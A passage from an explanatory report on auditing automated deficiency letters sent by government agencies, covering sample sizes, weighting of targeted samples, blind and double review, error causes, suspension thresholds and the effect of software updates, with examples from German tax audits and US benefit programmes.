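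These poor reviews also weakened the system's own evaluation. Federal and state working groups use the random cases to decide which risks the program should look for. If officials mostly follow the program's prompts, the random cases will wrongly make it look as if the program misses very little.

Rhineland-Palatinate cut its random selection from 3 percent of cases to 2 percent. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, that is still about 26,000 files. Officials can hardly examine that many in depth, and an agency needs far fewer to measure an error rate. Random checks also deter false claims, which is a reason to do more of them, but 500 careful reviews are more useful than 26,000 superficial ones for finding a program's mistakes.

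### List every letter and every pass

An agency that sends 2,000 automatic letters a month could start its audit by listing all of them, including those that came back undelivered, were later withdrawn or ended in a lapse. It also needs a list of the applications that the system passed. Each entry should give the date, the objections, the software version and whether a person saw the case before the letter went out, which Michigan's records did not always make clear.

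If the list used for sampling is incomplete, an audit can miss errors without anyone noticing. BAM compares the payments on its sampling lists with the total that each state reports separately, and publishes a warning if they differ by too much. A permit office could compare the number of letters on its list with the number its mail system sent. If the mail system sent 2,000 and the list contains 1,850, the missing 150 may all come from one faulty process.

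### How many letters are enough?

The number depends on how common errors are and how precisely the agency wants to measure them. If p is the expected error rate and m is the acceptable margin of error, the approximate sample size at 95 percent confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here an error means a letter with at least one unfounded objection. For an expected error rate of 5 percent and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 457 letters. If the auditors find an error rate of 5 percent, the agency can be reasonably confident that the true rate is between 3 and 7 percent.

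| Expected error rate | Margin of error | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 457 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1,825 |
| 10% | 2 points | 865 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many letters. The total number the agency sends makes little difference unless the sample is a large share of it, so an agency that sends a million letters needs about the same sample size as one that sends 24,000. But an agency that sends only 480 letters a year could get the same precision from about 235, because it would be examining nearly half of them.

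Forty letters a month add up to 480 a year, slightly more than the 457 needed. Suppose the agency also reviews 480 passed applications, and two people each spend 15 minutes on every file. The audit then takes 480 hours, which costs $28,800 at $60 an hour. At the same rate, it would cost $240,000 for an official to spend ten minutes checking each of the 24,000 letters before sending it.

A system can make mistakes even if an audit sample contains none. If auditors find no errors in 300 letters, the true error rate is probably below about 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent or more would produce 300 correct letters at most 4.9 percent of the time (0.99^300). At 24,000 letters a year, a 1 percent error rate would still mean 240 wrong letters.

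### Add a targeted sample

A random sample gives every letter the same chance of selection, so it measures the overall error rate. It is less useful for finding rare but serious problems, so auditors should also examine letters that applicants did not answer, objections under new rules, and letters to people who may have trouble responding, such as those who asked for an interpreter.

Auditors can't simply average the targeted letters with the rest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 letters went unanswered and 20 percent of those were wrong, compared with 5 percent of the 800 that applicants answered. The overall error rate is 8 percent, or 80 wrong letters. If auditors examined 50 letters from each group and pooled the results, they would expect an error rate of 12.5 percent, because unanswered letters would make up half of their sample but only a fifth of all letters.

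They can correct this by weighting each group's rate by its real share: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. BAM uses a similar method. The U.S. Department of Labor's *PIIA 2024 Methodology and Program Description* explains that states record how many claims they denied each week so that the sample can represent all of them.

Auditors need a large sample to compare error rates between groups. If 5 percent of recipients asked for an interpreter, a random sample of 480 letters would include about 24 sent to them. At a 5 percent error rate, auditors would expect to find about one wrong letter among the 24, which is too few to judge whether the group has a higher error rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 10 percent, they would need about 435 letters to each group. A small agency may have to combine several years of letters or accept that it will detect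 only large differences.

### Judge the file before seeing the letter

Reviewers should see the application as it was when the system checked it, along with the rules then in force. To guard against automation bias, they should write down any defects they find before they see the system's result.

If every file in the audit led to a deficiency letter, reviewers will know that the system objected to something in each one, even if the letters are hidden. The agency can prevent this by including applications that the system passed. The audit then measures missed deficiencies as well as unfounded objections.

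Documents that arrived after the letter should also stay hidden from the reviewer at first. If an applicant replied with a second copy of a bank statement, a reviewer who sees it may assume the first copy was missing.

Once reviewers have recorded their findings, they can open the letter and compare. The letter may correctly identify a defect they missed, so they should go back to the file and record a final judgement without deleting the first one. If the file does not settle the question, someone should call the applicant or ask the relevant specialist, as Seattle's intake staff did about the basement.

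The written instructions can borrow from the standards that Rhineland-Palatinate's audit office wanted for random tax cases. Reviewers should examine the whole file, ask for missing evidence and record their reasoning. They should not ignore errors below a certain amount or accept something just because it sounds plausible.

### Why 96 percent agreement can be poor

A second reviewer should judge the same file without seeing the first reviewer's findings. A more senior official then settles any disagreement and records the reason. If two experienced reviewers read a requirement differently, the rule may be unclear, and the agency should rewrite it before programming a computer to apply it.

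Agencies should be careful about reporting how often the reviewers agree, because a high overall rate can hide disagreement about which letters are wrong. Suppose each reviewer finds 24 wrong letters in a sample of 480, but only 15 of those are the same letters. Each has then found nine that the other considers correct. The reviewers agree on 462 of the 480 letters, or 96 percent, but on only 15 of the 33 that at least one of them considered wrong, or 45 percent.

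High overall agreement is easy to get because most letters are fine. Even two reviewers who each flagged 5 percent of the letters at random would agree on about 90 percent of them. The agency should therefore also report how often both reviewers identified the same errors.

### Record the cause and the harm

A bare error rate does not tell the agency what to fix. The German audit office criticised the tax administration for relying on the average amount of extra tax that random checks had produced, because averages did not explain why officials had changed an assessment. For each wrong letter, the auditors should record a cause that points to a remedy:

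| Cause | Example | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The program misread a document | A payslip photographed sideways | The document reader |
| The rule is out of date | A form that the agency abolished in January | The rule |
| The rule lacks an exception | A land survey for indoor work | The rule, or send such cases to an official |
| The agency's own data are wrong | A mistyped date of birth | The record, and any copies in other systems |
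| The letter is unclear | "Your application is incomplete" | The template |
| The letter did not arrive | An old address | The address, and the applicant's deadline |

The auditors should also record how each wrong letter affected the applicant. Suppose they find 24 wrong letters in a random sample of 480. In 22 cases the applicant sent a document again and lost a few minutes, but in the other two the agency closed a valid pension claim. The sample covers one letter in fifty, so the two closures suggest that the agency may have closed about 100 valid claims that year. With only two cases, the real number could be much lower or higher, but the agency should investigate without waiting for a more precise estimate.

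### Correct the other cases too

When an audit finds an error, the agency should correct it for that applicant, restore the original filing date and refund any extra fee. It should then search for other letters with the same cause, as it should after a successful dispute.

The random sample can help the agency judge whether its search was thorough. If six of the 480 sampled letters have the same cause, there are probably about 300 such letters among the 24,000 sent that year, with a reasonable range from sampling of about 110 to 650. If the agency's search finds only 40, it has probably missed some. It may have searched for one document format, for example, when the program had trouble with several.

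The agency should publish the results for each type of letter, with the number of files examined, the margin of error and the software version. An overall error rate of 5 percent might hide one objection that is wrong half the time. One model is American health insurance, where insurers on the federal marketplace have to report their denials by reason, such as a missing prior authorization or an excluded service, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. However, those figures do not show how many denials were wrong.

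Agencies can publish how often the system is wrong without helping people cheat, since nobody can evade tax by learning that, say, 5 percent of letters contain an error. Some agencies will still object that publication would help cheats, and that is a fair reason to hide the amount that triggers a check. German law keeps details of the tax risk systems secret if publishing them could undermine lawful taxation.

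### Who should do the audit?

Auditors should not work for the team that runs the system or for its vendor. The vendor can help explain errors but should not select the files or decide what counts as correct. Seattle's vendor adjusted its own checks during the pilot, which is acceptable while developing a tool but not when auditing it.

Reviewers need to know the rules, and the people who know them best usually work in the office under review. An agency could borrow experienced officials from another region for six months, or exchange files with a neighbouring authority that applies the same law. It should not judge reviewers by the number of files they finish or reward them for reporting a low error rate.

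Even independent reviewers need someone to check their work. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 396* describes how state investigators in the American unemployment programme audit their own state's decisions, while federal regional offices monitor the investigators and the Department reviews each state's programme every year. For SNAP payments, states review about 50,000 files a year and the Department of Agriculture reviews about half of those again, according to FOX 4's *USDA* (2026). In Rhineland-Palatinate, tax offices carried out their own random checks, and only a separate audit office showed how poor those checks were.

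An agency could sensibly have a separate internal unit audit its deficiency letters every month and an outside body, such as a public audit office or ombudsman, check them every year. The outside body could choose 50 of the files that the unit had examined and review them again. The unit should send the same report to the head of the agency and the outside body, so that a manager who promised savings from automation can't suppress it.

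### When should automatic sending stop?

An agency should decide in advance what audit result will make it suspend automatic letters. If it waits until it has the results, people who want to keep the system running will find reasons to treat a bad month as an exception.

For example, a rule might suspend automatic sending if auditors find six or more wrong letters in a monthly sample of 40. At the usual error rate of 5 percent, auditors would expect to find two, and the rule would cause a false alarm in about 1.4 percent of months. If the error rate jumped to 20 percent, it would trigger a suspension in about 84 percent of months.

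The table compares this rule with stricter ones, assuming that each letter has the same chance of being wrong:

| Suspend at | False alarm at a 5% error rate | Caught at 10% | Caught at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13.8% | 58% | 97% |
| 5 or more | 4.8% | 37% | 92% |
| 6 or more | 1.4% | 21% | 84% |

The six-error rule often misses smaller increases in the error rate. If the rate doubled to 10 percent, the agency would have only about an even chance of noticing within three months. Sampling 100 letters a month, with a limit of 11 errors, would raise the chance of catching a doubling to 42 percent a month while keeping false alarms at about 1.1 percent. The chance of catching a jump to a 20 percent error rate would be above 99 percent.

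The best limit depends on what a suspension involves. The agency can keep sending letters during a suspension if officials check each one until someone finds the cause. Checking 2,000 letters at ten minutes each costs about $20,000 a month. A false alarm is therefore expensive but doesn't harm applicants, whereas a month at a 20 percent error rate means 400 wrong letters instead of the usual 100. If many of those letters could end an application, an agency should accept more false alarms and choose the limit of five.

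The agency can also suspend one kind of objection and keep sending the rest. If five of the six errors concern bank statements, it has no reason to delay letters about missing signatures. Some errors should trigger an investigation regardless of the count, such as a misread date that caused a valid asylum claim to lapse.

### What the auditors can't see

Reviewers make mistakes, which can push the measured error rate up or down. Suppose 5 percent of letters are wrong, and reviewers recognise 80 percent of those but also mark 2 percent of the correct letters as wrong. They will report a rate of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059, or 5.9 percent. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of mistake happen to partly offset each other. About a third of the letters reported as wrong are actually correct, and an agency that changed its rules in response to all the reported errors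 would make some rules worse.

Sometimes the system is right and the official is wrong. In Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Jahresbericht 2025 Beitrag Nr. 13* (2025), auditors in another German state found seven cases in which tax offices had counted a taxpayer's losses twice, although the risk system had correctly flagged the problem. When reviewers and the system disagree, the official who settles the case should go back to the evidence and not assume that the humans are right, as Seattle's comparison with staff decisions did.

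Auditors can tell from a file that a letter was wrong, but they can rarely tell whether it made the applicant give up. An agency could call a sample of people who withdrew or never replied and ask what happened. The calls would still miss people who abandoned the online form before submitting it, or who never applied because a friend had received a confusing letter.

An audit can also find errors too late to help the people affected. If a software update on 1 March raises the error rate from 5 to 20 percent, and the auditors review March's sample during April, the agency may have sent 4,000 letters by the time it reacts. About 800 would be wrong, 600 more than usual, and with a 14-day cure period many of the deadlines would already have passed. If the auditors instead reviewed ten letters each week within a few days, they would need about 30 letters on average to find six errors at a 20 percent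 error rate, so the agency could suspend automatic sending after about three weeks. It would still have sent roughly 1,500 letters by then.

A new version of the software also makes the old results unreliable. If the agency changes its model in June, the letters it audited from January to May came from a system it no longer uses. An agency that updates its model every three months and samples 40 letters a month would audit only 120 letters from each version, too few for a precise estimate. At a 5 percent error rate, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

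Before switching to the new model, the agency can test it on old applications that reviewers have already judged and look at every case where the result has changed. It should keep some of those applications from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model until it passes that set. This test can reveal that a new version no longer recognises one bank's statements, but it won't cover a form that the bank introduces next month. The agency should therefore check a larger sample of live letters for the first few weeks after each change.
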